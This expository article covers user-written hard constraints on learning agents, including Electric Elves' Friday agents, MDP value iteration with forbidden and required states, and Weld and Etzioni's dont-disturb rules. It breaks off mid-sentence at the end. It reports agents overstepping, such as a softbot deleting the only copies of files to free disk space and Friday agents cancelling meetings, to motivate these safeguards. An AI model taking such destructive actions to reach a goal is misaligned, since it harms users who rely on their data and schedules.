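# User-written hard constraints on agents that learn about their users

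## Agents that learn about their users, and why users asked for rules

An adaptive agent is a program that acts for a user and changes its behaviour as it learns. A typical example is a calendar assistant that moves meetings when its owner is running late. The agent keeps a user model, which is a set of estimates of what the user wants, what she does and how she is likely to answer the agent's questions. These estimates start out rough and improve as the agent observes the user and collects her answers, and the agent's behaviour changes with them.

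Users do not always want an agent's behavior to change as it learns about them. For example, a user may want a rule that the agent never moves her meetings to the lunch hour. If the agent treats the rule as a soft constraint, breaking it carries a finite penalty, and the agent will still choose a lunchtime meeting when the benefits are large enough. If it treats the rule as a hard constraint, no expected benefit can outweigh it. The difference shows mainly when the agent has learned something that makes breaking the rule look like a good idea.

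Programmers have always built fixed limits into software, but letting users write the limits for an agent that keeps learning is less familiar. An early attempt came from Electric Elves, a team of personal assistant agents that researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute began using in their own offices in June 2000.

### Choosing what to do about a late user

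The standard mathematical description of such an agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice that consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Suppose an agent's user has a meeting at three o'clock. A state describes the situation in as much detail as the choice requires. For example, it is 2:55, the user is still in her office and nobody has moved the meeting yet. The actions are what the agent can do, such as asking her, waiting, pushing the meeting back by fifteen minutes or cancelling it. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state after each action. If the agent asks, for instance, she may or may not reply within five minutes. These probabilities contain most of the agent's model of its user. Rewards are numbers that measure how good or bad each step is, such as a positive number for a meeting that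 everyone attends and a negative number for every minute that colleagues wait.

A policy assigns an action to every state. To find the policy with the highest expected total reward, programmers commonly use value iteration, which gives every state a provisional value V and then revises all the values over and over by the formula

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. So the value of a state is the value of the best action in it, counting what is likely to happen afterwards. Once the values stop changing, the best policy is to take the action that achieves the maximum in each state.

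As an invented example, suppose it is three o'clock, the user is missing, and delaying the meeting at once is worth 5 points. Asking her first takes up colleagues' time worth 2 points. The outcome is then worth 10 if she replies and 4 if she doesn't. If she replies with probability p, asking is worth −2 + 10p + 4(1 − p), which is 2 + 6p. At p = 0.6, asking is worth 5.6, so the best policy is to ask. At p = 0.4, it is worth 4.4, so the best policy is to delay the meeting without asking. The best policy switches at p = 0.5 with no intermediate behaviour, so a small revision of one estimate can completely change the behaviour the user sees.

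In these terms, a soft constraint is an additional negative reward, while a hard constraint rules out the state or action.

### Electric Elves and its first way of learning

*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes a system of about 15 agents that ran around the clock from 1 June 2000. Nine were personal agents, each assigned to a different person. The others included a flight tracker, a scheduler and two matchmakers, which looked for people with the right skills or interests. Each personal agent was called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) gives the fullest account of how the Fridays made decisions. It reports ten heavy users between June and December 2000, with five to ten Fridays running at any one time.

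Friday tracked its user's location using her calendar, her computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS receiver on a Palm VII handheld outside it. If she looked unlikely to reach a meeting in time, Friday sent a message to her phone or handheld offering to cancel the meeting, delay it or let the others go ahead without her. Once there was a decision, her Friday notified the other Fridays, which notified their users. The agents also held an auction to choose a presenter for the weekly research meeting, in which each Friday could bid on its user's behalf, stating whether the user was able and willing to present. They ordered lunch by fax as well.

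The published accounts differ slightly. Chalupsky and colleagues report 1,128 monitored meetings by the end of the year, while Scerri and colleagues report nearly 700 over the same seven months. Chalupsky and colleagues also say Friday had no autonomy in ordering meals, whereas Scerri and colleagues list meal ordering among the four decisions in which Friday could choose between acting and asking, though with simpler machinery than the others. Neither difference affects the history of the rules, which mostly concerns meetings.

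The hard part was deciding whether to act or to ask. Asking about everything would have annoyed users and saved no time, but Friday often had only a vague idea of where its user was, let alone what she intended, so never asking would have led to serious mistakes. Researchers call the general problem adjustable autonomy. Its central step is a transfer of control, in which the agent hands a decision to the user or takes it back.

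The first version tried to learn the answer from each user with C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees. C4.5 finds the attribute that best separates past cases with different outcomes, splits the cases on that attribute, and repeats the process within each group. The result is a tree of questions (how many people are attending? where is the user now?) with a prediction at the end of each branch. Friday built two trees for each user. One predicted which action she would choose, and the other predicted whether she would let Friday make that kind of decision alone.

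Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000), in *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*, report a two-week pilot of this method with five people and their real meeting schedules. Whenever Friday proposed a remedy for a meeting in trouble, a dialogue box gave the reason, listed the options and offered a checkbox for whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations. The tree for actions used eleven attributes and the tree for autonomy used twelve, including the user's seniority, the time and place of the meeting and the number of attendees. For one of the more experienced users, the agent stopped making errors after ten meetings, and he gave it full autonomy. Another experienced user tended to pick a different remedy each time, his agent kept making errors, and he gave it no autonomy. With only 20 cases for the first user and 10 for the second, the pilot is weak evidence of how well the trees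 predicted in general.

When the second tree predicted that the user would want to decide, Friday asked her and waited for a reply, with no time limit. Meanwhile, colleagues waited in the meeting room with no word from the missing person's agent. The researchers therefore added a timeout. If the user didn't reply within five minutes, Friday acted on its own, following the first tree.

### Four failures

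Performance improved with the timeout, but Scerri and colleagues describe four "dramatic failures" that occurred once the system was running day and night.

Milind Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting between Tambe, one of the researchers, and the director of his division. This happened because C4.5 had over-generalised from a handful of examples and learned a rule that covered cases it should not have.

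David Pynadath's Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Here the timeout was at fault, because it forced the agent to choose when it had no good basis for a choice.

Another Friday agent delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't account for the irritation of the people waiting, because neither decision tree had a way to measure it.

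The last failure also involved Tambe, whose Friday volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. C4.5 had over-generalised from a few examples, and although Friday asked him first, the timeout ran out before he answered and the bad rule took effect.

More training data would have helped with the over-generalised rules, and Scerri and colleagues concede that with a very large amount of it, C4.5 might in theory have learned to avoid all four problems. The 50 delays are harder to attribute to a shortage of examples. Even if the agent had correctly predicted all 50 times that the user would like five more minutes, the delays together would still have ruined the afternoon for other people.

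The timeout applied exactly when the second tree predicted that the user wanted to keep the decision. If she did not reply within five minutes, the decision went to the first tree, which she had presumably declined to rely on. Any limit she had taught her agent through weeks of checkboxes therefore lasted only five minutes. In the figures that Scerri and colleagues later used for their model, a user at her workstation took five minutes to reply on average, a user on a Palm handheld took an hour, and a user deciding whether to present at a research meeting took about two days. If response times follow the exponential distribution they assume, the chance of a reply within five minutes is about 63% at the workstation, 8% on the handheld and well under 1% for the presentation. In the last two cases, the user would usually not have replied before the timeout, and Friday treated her silence as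 permission to decide.

### From trees to MDPs

The researchers replaced the trees with MDPs. The meeting MDP had 2,800 states per meeting, mainly because it divided time very finely. Each state recorded, among other things, who controlled the decision, where the user was, how long remained before the meeting, and how the current start time compared with the original one. The reward increased with the value of the meeting and of the user's presence at it. It included penalties for keeping others waiting, moving the meeting, and bothering the user, with a larger penalty for a phone message than for a dialogue box on her screen. Value iteration then produced the policy. Chalupsky and colleagues give an example in which the agent consults the user if she has not arrived five minutes before the start, waits if she is still missing at the start, and delays the meeting by fifteen minutes if she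 is missing five minutes after that.

In this design, Friday takes a decision back from the user when the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of the user's better judgement, not simply because a time limit has passed. It can also use a delay to gain time instead of making a risky choice. The researchers report that Friday never repeated any of the four mistakes.

The reward function also contained both kinds of constraint. The first three times Friday moved a given meeting, it incurred a finite penalty that depended on factors such as the number of attendees and the length of the delay. From the fourth time on, the penalty was infinite. In an experiment with the model, Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting and found that a third delay became worthwhile in some states, despite its normally large penalty. No finite penalty for waiting could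 have made a fourth delay worthwhile. But the designers chose this limit, and a user who found two delays intolerable had no say in it.

The agents kept learning under the new scheme. Chalupsky and colleagues mention that the MDPs could learn some likelihoods, such as the chance that a user would reach a meeting on time, and that the team planned to give learning a larger role to fit each agent more closely to its user. When a learned estimate changes, the policy computed from it can change too, and a user who sees only the agent's actions gets no warning, even when the new policy is better.

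The arithmetic of the late user suggests how this can happen. An estimate that drifts from 0.55 to 0.45 is a minor correction from the agent's side, but on the user's side an agent that always asked has stopped asking. Something similar turned up when Scerri and colleagues varied the average time that a user took to reply and counted the states in which the policy was to ask. The count stayed fairly level over long stretches and changed abruptly in between. (The reward settings of the deployed system were another matter: they lay in ranges where small changes made little difference.)

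Users had also been adapting to their agents. Some began arriving a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and moved the meeting. Such a habit depends on a guess about what the agent will do, and a change to the agent's policy can make that guess wrong as easily when the new policy is better as when it is worse.

### Two reasons for letting users write rules

Scerri and colleagues report that once the system was in daily use, users sometimes wanted a say in how their agents divided up decisions, for instance to make sure that they made a decision themselves in particular circumstances. The researchers therefore let users state limits directly, in a small language for forbidding or requiring particular states and actions. They gave two reasons for this, which are in tension.

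The first argument is that users have knowledge the agent needs. An MDP yields the best policy only if its probabilities and rewards are right, and users often know better than the designer how good their own decisions are and how likely they are to reply. Few of them could express this knowledge as a reward function. The agent could learn it by watching, but Scerri and colleagues point out that this might take an arbitrarily large number of interactions, during which the agent would be working without what the user already knew. A user who always makes the decision herself when she is in her office at meeting time can state that as a rule in a minute, and the agent then has the knowledge immediately.

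The second argument is that a guarantee lets users count on what the agent will do. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, wrote that people who deal with agents "want guarantees of safety", and that these might go beyond the agent's initial idea of how best to divide decisions between itself and its user. Scerri and colleagues likewise present the constraints as guarantees on the agent's behaviour that make the method better suited to work where mistakes have serious consequences.

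If rules exist to supply knowledge the agent lacks, they become less valuable as the agent learns. Suppose a user has forbidden her agent to act alone while she is in the office, and two years of records show that she ignores half its questions there. On the argument from knowledge, the rule was a useful first guess that is now out of date, and a soft constraint, open to revision, would have served her better. On the argument from dependability, the records are irrelevant, because she wrote the rule so that she would not have to wonder what the agent had concluded about her, and she needs it more as the agent learns more. Only the argument from dependability supports a constraint that is hard in the full sense.

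The evidence that users wanted such rules comes from one research group using its own software. In three of the four failures, the person whose agent misfired had co-written the article that reports them. These people understood the system about as well as anyone could, so it is telling that they still wanted a way to constrain it. But the evidence doesn't show how many ordinary office workers would want such rules, or could write them.

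There are four main views on where a user's limits should come from and what should enforce them. Users can write rules that the agent must never break; the agent can instead use a learned model of the user to weigh the downsides of its actions, without such rules; it can ask users about their limits; or a separate component outside the learning agent can enforce them. Their supporters disagree about whether a guarantee still holds when the agent learns or makes errors, whether users can write the rules they mean, and how much useful adaptation the rules prevent.

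## The case for rules that are never broken

The idea that an agent should never break certain rules grew out of a worry that an agent that carries out orders by any means that works will sometimes choose a destructive one. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives two examples. In the first, a user tells a softbot, a software agent that issues commands to a computer, to bring disk use below 90%, and it succeeds by deleting documents that exist nowhere else. In the second, a robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

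Weld and Etzioni took their title from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which robots must obey people except when obeying would injure someone. They also borrowed his ranking, which puts avoiding harm before following orders, however much the order matters to the person who gives it. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and warned that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe.

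One option for preventing harm was a utility function, which assigns a number to every state of the world. Harm then becomes one quantity to weigh among others, and the agent has to search for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every possible plan. Another option was to have the agent prove in a general temporal logic that each action was harmless before taking it, but the proofs would need far too much computation. Engineers could also build safe reflexes into a simpler agent, but they would have to do so again for every goal and for every user with a different notion of harm. That difference between users is a good reason to keep an agent's limits in a list outside the program, where they can be changed for each user without rebuilding the agent.

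Weld and Etzioni chose a small language of rules. It can express less than a utility function, but it lets a planner stop at the first plan that reaches the goal without breaking a rule.

### No new violations

The central rule in this language is dont-disturb(C), where C is a logical statement about the world. An agent keeps the rule if none of its actions turns C from true to false. To put this exactly, let W₀ describe the world when the agent receives its order, and let W₁, …, Wₙ describe the world after each of the n actions in its plan. Let θ be any way of replacing the variables in C with particular objects. Then for every θ and every step j,

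if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

where W ⊨ Cθ means that Cθ follows from the description W. The rule that would have saved the documents is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The rule requires that every file f either is on a backup tape or still exists. Deleting a file that has no backup breaks the rule, but the softbot can still delete a file that is on tape.

The definition covers only violations that the agent adds. Suppose the rule is that all files belonging to a user named Gore should be closed to other readers, and one of them is already open when the order arrives. The agent doesn't have to close that file, but it must avoid opening any others.

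Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because each one prohibits only changes, so an agent can satisfy them all by doing nothing. Given dont-disturb(the door is open) and dont-disturb(the door is shut), whichever statement is true at the start must stay true and the other has no effect, so the agent leaves the door alone. Ordinary rules, which require a statement to be true over some period, can contradict each other. If one rule requires the door to be open at noon and another requires it to be shut at noon, no behaviour satisfies both. Whether a set of ordinary rules is consistent is also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle it in every case.

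Weld and Etzioni go further and allow a rule built from a contradiction, dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), which they read as an instruction not to change whether P is true of anything. (As a single statement the contradiction is never true to begin with, so by the definition it would impose nothing. Their reading works if the agent checks the two halves separately.)

The drawback of consistency is that the agent can always keep its rules by doing nothing, so the rules never require it to help or to stop anyone else from doing damage. Weld and Etzioni considered adding a parameter to specify whose violations the agent should prevent, such as its own, those of a user called Sam, or everyone's. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying, and thought it might spend all its time checking for danger instead of working.

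### What the planner does about a threat

Weld and Etzioni's planner builds a plan by adding actions, and it tests each action before adding it. It compares every effect of the action with every dont-disturb constraint and works out the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. For example, after a command deletes paper.tex, paper.tex is no longer a file, and this breaks the constraint if paper.tex is not on tape. If the planner finds such a condition, it can respond in four ways.

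It can disavow the threat if the effect was already true at the start, because the action then adds no violation. This doesn't help with paper.tex, because that file exists.

The planner can confront a threat if the action is harmful only in certain circumstances. It adds a step to make sure those circumstances do not hold when it acts. For instance, a copy command may destroy an old file only when the new file has the same name, so the planner can rename the old file first. Deleting a file always destroys it, so the planner cannot confront that threat.

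The planner can evade the threat by ensuring that the effect does not break the rule. Here, it can write paper.tex to tape before deleting the file.

Otherwise it must refuse the action and look for another way to free disk space. If it finds none, it refuses the whole order.

Evasion matters to the case for hard rules because people tend to see such rules only as obstacles. In this example, the user still gets her disk space, and the agent makes a backup it would not otherwise have made. The rule prevented one way of doing the job and left the planner to find a better one. But the outcome depends on what the agent can do. A softbot that couldn't write to tape would have had to refuse.

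Testing an action against a constraint takes little compute. The running time grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. It is harder to predict how the test changes the search for a plan. Refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore, which may speed up the search, but it may also force the planner to look much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever.

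### Orders between two kinds of rule

Some rules would be absurd to enforce at every moment. If mail files had to stay compressed, for example, the agent could never uncompress them to search them. For such cases Weld and Etzioni define restore(C), which lets the agent make C false along the way. If C was true at the start, it must be true at the end, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

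The planner handles restore constraints in a second phase. It first finds a safe plan for the user's goal without considering tidiness. It then lists what each action in the plan has disturbed and adds cleaning-up goals, such as compressing the mail files again. Cleaning can also make a mess, as when wiping a kitchen counter drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner tests the new actions as well. If every way of reaching a cleaning-up goal fails, it abandons that goal and moves on to the next.

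This produces a strict ranking in which dont-disturb constraints override the user's goals, and the user's goals override restore constraints. The softbot refuses to delete the only copy of a paper even when its user orders it to free the space, but it will leave a file uncompressed if it can't carry out the order otherwise. The scheme has no weights, so no number of uncompressed files is a reason to ignore an order, and no order is important enough to justify deleting the paper.

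Planning in two phases can miss a tidy plan. If two actions would each achieve the goal and the planner chooses the one that leaves a permanent mess, the second phase cannot switch to the other. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in the cases they investigated, which they attribute to most actions in software and kitchens being easy to undo.

Some harms do not fit the ranking. Wasting resources is harmful, but an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, so an absolute ban on using up resources would stop it from cooking. Weld and Etzioni suggest a rule that the agent use as little as possible, but they point out that finding the plan that uses the least may require examining every plan, which they had hoped to avoid. Hard rules suit harms with a clear boundary, such as the loss of the last copy of a file.

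The guarantee also assumes that the agent knows the starting state completely and correctly, that nothing changes except through its own actions, and that every action has exactly the effects it predicts. None of these assumptions was true of Electric Elves. Friday was often unsure where its user was, people moved around and changed their plans without it, and its questions to the user might go unanswered. In such a world, "no action may make C false" could rule out any action that might make C false, or only those that probably would. Weld and Etzioni called weakening their assumptions the most important question they had left open.

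### Rules for an uncertain world

*Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms* took up that question. Scerri and colleagues replaced the predictable world of classical planning with an MDP and introduced four types of constraint, defined in terms of the probabilities that a policy produces.

| Constraint | What the policy must guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | Probability 0 of ever entering the state | The meeting is at 12 PM |
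| Forbidden action | Probability 0 of ever entering the state and taking the action there | Doing anything but asking when the user is in her office at meeting time |
| Required state | Probability 1 of eventually entering the state | Colleagues know whether the user is coming |
| Required action | Probability 1 of eventually entering the state and taking the action there | Asking the user while she is at her workstation |

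(The two examples of requirements are invented.)

Requiring a probability of 0 resolves the ambiguity in the strictest way. The agent's policy must never lead to a forbidden state, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching one breaks the rule. Forbidding an action in a state is narrower, because the agent may enter the state as long as it takes a different action there.

Users entered their rules in a tool by describing situations by their features, such as the time of the meeting or the location of the user. They could combine features and use comparisons such as "not equal to" and "greater than". Some users of Electric Elves forbade their agents to reschedule meetings to lunchtime by entering meeting-time = 12 PM, which the system applied to every matching state. Others forbade their agents to act alone in certain situations by entering action ≠ "ask". Scerri and colleagues also show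 a rule that makes Friday hand over the decision five minutes before a meeting if it has already told colleagues something about the user's attendance.

Rules that forbid actions have effects beyond the situations they describe. If a user's rules together exclude every action in some state, the agent can obey them only by staying out of that state. Any action that might lead there is then forbidden too, which may leave an earlier state with no permitted action, and so on backwards. This process is called constraint propagation. Without it, an agent could obey every rule until it reached a state where every action was forbidden.

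Unlike a dont-disturb constraint, a forbidden-state constraint can be violated even when the agent has changed nothing. If a colleague books a meeting for noon, the forbidden-state version of the lunch rule is broken from the start, while the dont-disturb version does not apply. A forbidden-state constraint also covers every route into the state, including those that depend on other people's decisions. Friday may not delay a meeting even once if its model allows for a colleague then moving the meeting to noon.

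Doing nothing is no longer safe either. Waiting is one of Friday's actions, and while Friday waits, time passes and the user may not appear. Users can therefore write sets of rules that no policy satisfies, which was impossible under Weld and Etzioni's definition. An agent that accepts such rules needs a way to detect when they cannot all be kept.

### A value with three parts

Ordinary value iteration gives each state a single number, its expected total reward. Scerri and colleagues replace the number with a triple, ⟨F, N, U⟩. F is true if the state is itself forbidden or if the agent might go on from it to break a forbidding rule. N is the set of requirements the agent is sure to meet from that state. U is the usual expected utility. A state with the value ⟨true, {c}, 0.3⟩ carries some risk of breaking a forbidding rule, guarantees only requirement c, and has an expected utility of 0.3.

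The calculation starts with what is true of each state taken alone: whether a user's rule forbids it, which required states it matches, and the reward R(s) for being in it. Each round of updates then computes a triple for every action a in every state s:

F(s, a) = [a rule forbids s] ∨ [a rule forbids a in s] ∨ ⋁ F(s′)

N(s, a) = {required states that s matches} ∪ {required actions met by taking a in s} ∪ ⋂ N(s′)

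U(s, a) = R(s) + R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′)

The symbols ⋁, ⋂ and Σ run over the possible next states s′. The value of s is the triple of its best action. The rounds continue until the values stop changing.

In the line for F, a single forbidden successor, however unlikely, rules out an action. In the line for N, an action gets credit for a future requirement only if every possible successor guarantees it. Only the line for U takes an average, in which unlikely outcomes count for little. An ordinary MDP puts everything, including penalties, into such an average, so a small enough risk of something terrible can be worth taking.

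The agent prefers any action whose F is false to any action whose F is true. If two actions have the same F, it prefers the one that meets more requirements, and it compares their estimated utilities only if they tie on requirements too. This resembles Weld and Etzioni's ranking, but adds requirements between prohibitions and estimated utility.

The ordering has a small gap. Scerri and colleagues define "more requirements" as a larger set that contains the smaller one. If one action guarantees only requirement A and another guarantees only requirement B, neither set contains the other, so the published ordering does not determine which action is better. An implementation would need another rule, such as letting the user rank her requirements.

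The extra work is modest. The agent can check each constraint independently, so the time for each round grows only in proportion to the number of constraints. Storage grows with the number of requirements, because N lists them, but not with the number of prohibitions, because F is a single true-or-false entry however many there are.

Utility comes last in the ordering, so the agent can also split the calculation into two phases. In the first, it propagates the constraints and computes only F and N. It then discards every combination of state and action that breaks a rule, and in the second phase runs ordinary value iteration on the rest. Scerri and colleagues show that this gives the same values as the single-phase version wherever all the constraints can be satisfied. They also found that rules reduced the time it took to find the best policy, because the second phase considers fewer combinations.

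The first phase, which determines what is forbidden, doesn't use rewards. It uses probabilities only to check whether each transition is possible, so a new estimate of how often the user replies changes what is forbidden only if the estimate goes to or from zero.

### The meeting that must not move to noon

An invented example shows the calculation at work. A user is late for a meeting at 11:30, and she has forbidden her agent to let meetings move to 12:00. The agent has two options:

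- It can delay the meeting to 11:45, at a cost of 1. If it then waits, the meeting goes well with probability 0.9, for a value of 10, and slips to noon with probability 0.1, for a value of 8. The only other action at 11:45 is to postpone again, which moves the meeting to noon for certain.
- It can ask the user what to do, at a cost of 0.5. With probability 0.6 this leads to an outcome worth 9, and with probability 0.4 to an outcome worth 4. Neither outcome puts the meeting at noon.

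Without a rule, the agent would wait at 11:45, because waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8 and postponing again is worth 8. Delaying at 11:30 is therefore worth −1 + 9.8 = 8.8, while asking is worth −0.5 + 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.5, so the agent delays the meeting.

With the rule added, noon is forbidden from the start. In the first round of updates, the agent finds that both actions at 11:45 can lead to noon, so 11:45 becomes forbidden although no rule mentions it. In the second round, delaying at 11:30 becomes forbidden because it leads to a forbidden state. The example has no requirements, so N is empty throughout.

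| Time | Action | Value ⟨F, N, U⟩ |
|---|---|---|
| 11:45 | Wait | ⟨true, ∅, 9.8⟩ |
| 11:45 | Postpone again | ⟨true, ∅, 8⟩ |
| 11:30 | Delay to 11:45 | ⟨true, ∅, 8.8⟩ |
| 11:30 | Ask | ⟨false, ∅, 6.5⟩ |

The agent compares F first and asks, for an expected utility of 6.5.

By the agent's own estimates, this is a bad trade, because it gives up 2.3 points to avoid a one-in-ten chance of an outcome only 2 points worse than the best one. (A finite penalty on noon would have to exceed 23 points to change the decision here, and would have to be larger still if the slip were less likely.) But those estimates rely on a value of 8 for a noon meeting, and the user may have written the rule because she knows that value is wrong. For example, she may pick up a child from nursery at lunchtime, which the agent's model doesn't include. Since the agent compares F before U, an error in the value of noon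 can't lead it to break her rule, and neither can anything it later learns about how highly her colleagues value noon meetings.

Constraint propagation goes back only as far as necessary. Suppose the agent could also start the meeting without her at 11:45, for a value of 8 and with no chance of a move to noon. Then 11:45 would no longer be forbidden. Delaying would be worth −1 + 8 = 7, which beats 6.5, so the agent would delay the meeting and, if she was still missing at 11:45, start without her. The rule would still exclude waiting at 11:45, but it would no longer affect the decision at 11:30. In general, the algorithm finds the best policy among those that obey the rules, so the user gives up only as much utility as her rules require under the agent's model.

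Whether a constraint forbids an action or a state also matters. If the user had forbidden postponing to noon instead of being at noon, the agent would be permitted to wait at 11:45 despite the one-in-ten chance of a slip, and it would delay the meeting as if there were no rule. "Don't move my meetings to noon" could mean either. Forbidding the state makes the agent responsible for where the meeting ends up, not just for its own actions.

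### Why the guarantees hold

Scerri and colleagues prove one theorem for prohibitions and another for requirements. By the first, an agent following the computed policy from a state s will break a forbidding rule with probability zero if and only if F is false in the value of s.

The proof sorts states by the smallest number of steps in which the policy could lead to a violation. States at distance zero break a rule immediately, and the algorithm marks them as forbidden directly. A state at distance one has a possible successor at distance zero, so the algorithm marks it in the next round. Each later round marks the states one step further away, until every state from which a violation is possible has been marked. The algorithm marks no other states, because if the policy can never lead from a state to a violation, the same is true of all its successors, and no mark can spread from them.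 In the noon example, noon is at distance zero and 11:45 is at distance one. From 11:30 the policy is to ask, which never leads to noon, so 11:30 stays unmarked.

One short path to a violation is enough to make a state unsafe, but requirements need a different measure because the agent may not take the short path to a required state. The proof therefore sorts states by the largest number of steps that could pass before the agent meets the requirement. If that number is finite, the agent is sure to meet the requirement.

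A problem arises when the agent's actions can loop. Suppose the user requires that her agent eventually get an answer from her, and she replies to each question with probability 0.6. The chance that she ignores ten questions in a row is about one in 9,500, and the chance that she ignores every question is zero, so the agent meets the requirement as defined in terms of probability. But no fixed number of questions guarantees an answer, so the largest possible number of steps is infinite. Scerri and colleagues chose to count such cases as failures. This makes the algorithm stricter than the definition, and it will sometimes report that it can't guarantee something that is practically certain.

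There is also a problem in the opposite direction, which the proof sketch for requirements doesn't address. Suppose a user requires her agent to ask her something eventually, and waiting leaves the situation exactly as it was. In the first round, the agent finds that asking meets the requirement, so it records the requirement as met from that state. In the second round, it finds that waiting leads back to the same state, so waiting also counts as meeting the requirement. Asking and waiting are now tied on requirements, and the agent chooses between them by utility. If asking is unpleasant and the agent discounts later unpleasantness, it will prefer to wait every time. It will never ask, even though its value for the state lists the requirement as met.

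This hardly matters for meetings, because time passes whenever Friday waits and each postponement changes the recorded start time, so the same state does not recur. In a setting without a deadline, the algorithm would need an extra condition, for example that each step must bring the agent closer to meeting the requirement. Prohibitions don't have this weakness, because an agent that keeps putting off a forbidden action is doing what its user asked. So the evidence for the guarantee is strongest for prohibitions, which are also the kind of rule that Scerri and colleagues describe users writing.

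### When rules conflict

Prohibitions and requirements can conflict. Suppose the original noon example, which has no option of starting the meeting early, also includes a requirement r that the agent delay the 11:30 meeting if the user is missing. Delaying then has the value ⟨true, {r}, 8.8⟩, and asking has ⟨false, ∅, 6.5⟩. Delaying is better on requirements and utility, but the agent compares prohibitions first, so it asks the user and leaves the requirement unmet.

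Scerri and colleagues note that a designer can reverse this priority by changing the ordering. The agent would then delay the meeting and accept the risk of noon. Neither order is right for every user. A user may care more about requiring her agent to warn colleagues of her absence than about prohibiting messages after six o'clock. The published ordering applies one priority to all prohibitions and requirements, so she could not express that preference for these two rules alone.

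Whichever order the designer chooses, the agent can detect the conflict from the value of its current state, without further computation. If F is true, the policy it has computed may break a prohibition. If a requirement is missing from N, the policy does not guarantee it. The two theorems justify these conclusions, and Scerri and colleagues propose that the agent use them to notify the user that it may violate a rule and that her rules may conflict. The agent can do this as soon as it has computed the policy, whereas the four failures of the first Electric Elves system came to light only after the agents had acted.

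The agent can warn its user more precisely about requirements than about prohibitions. N lists the requirements that the agent will meet, so the agent can name the ones it will not. F records only that some prohibition is at risk, because Scerri and colleagues treat all such violations as equally bad and do not track which rule is involved. A user with a dozen prohibitions would learn that her agent might break at least one of them, but not which. The agent could find out more by leaving out one rule at a time and repeating the constraint propagation. This would take little computation, since the first phase needs no utilities. If a single rule is causing the conflict, it would also show her which rule she could relax so that the agent could obey the others.

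## The case for weighing costs with a learned user model

The rule in the noon example leaves the user 2.3 points worse off by her agent's estimates, and it is worth having only because those estimates leave out the nursery pickup. Someone who prefers learned models to rules would correct the estimates and drop the rule. An agent that knew how much a noon meeting disrupts this user's day would avoid noon anyway, and it could also make exceptions. Suppose the director of her division can see her only at noon, on a day when her partner is collecting the child. She would want that meeting, and an agent with a good model of her preferences would book it, but a hard rule would block it.

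On this view, an action is bad when its expected costs exceed its benefits. The costs include the harm done by a wrong decision, the annoyance of an interruption and the time other people lose while the agent waits for a reply. An agent that counts all of these needs no list of forbidden actions, because it will avoid those actions whenever their costs outweigh their benefits. The user doesn't have to write any rules, and the model improves as the agent learns. This depends on the agent estimating the costs roughly correctly, and designs differ in how many costs they count.

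### Thresholds on confidence

One early design did not count costs at all. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, described a calendar assistant that learned by watching how its user answered invitations. It stored each situation with the user's response, using 32 features of the meeting, any conflicting meetings and her schedule for that day and week. When a new invitation arrived, it found the five most similar situations in its memory and predicted a response from what she had done in them, giving more weight to the closest. It then calculated its confidence in the prediction:

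confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) / (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂)/m

Here m is the number of past situations consulted, which was five. Among those similar enough to count, n₁ is the number in which the user took the predicted action, and d₁ is the distance from the new situation to the nearest of them. The quantities n₂ and d₂ are defined the same way for situations in which the user took any other action. A negative result counts as zero.

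For example, suppose the user accepted four of the five most similar invitations, the nearest at distance 2, and declined the fifth, at distance 6. The agent predicts that she will accept, with confidence 1 − (2/4)/(6/1), or about 0.92. If she had accepted three, the nearest at distance 2, and declined two, the nearest at distance 3, its confidence would be about 0.56.

In this design, the user sets two confidence thresholds, which later designers usually called the tell-me and do-it thresholds. Above the lower one, the agent shows her its prediction, its confidence and, if she wants them, its reasons. Above the higher one, it may act without checking with her. Kozierok and Maes expected a user to delegate little at first and more as she saw the predictions improve. They tested the learning on simulated meetings among eight hypothetical people, so they could measure the accuracy of the predictions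 but not whether real users would come to trust them.

Kozierok and Maes also suggested that a user might let the agent act alone only on meetings that are at least a set amount of time away. That condition is a rule because the agent may not answer an invitation on its own if the meeting starts in ten minutes, however confident it is.

Confidence alone is a poor guide to action because it doesn't reflect how bad a mistake would be. With a do-it threshold of 0.9, the agent needs the same confidence to accept an invitation to coffee as to turn down the director.

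### Thresholds derived from costs

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a threshold that depends on the cost of mistakes. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, worked on top of Microsoft's Outlook calendar and email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability p that she wanted to schedule something. Its developers first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it kept learning from which messages led her to open her calendar.

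There are four possible outcomes, since LookOut can act or not and the user can want its help or not. Let u(A, G) be the value of acting when she wants help and u(A, ¬G) the value of acting when she doesn't, with u(¬A, G) and u(¬A, ¬G) for doing nothing. Acting and doing nothing are equally good when

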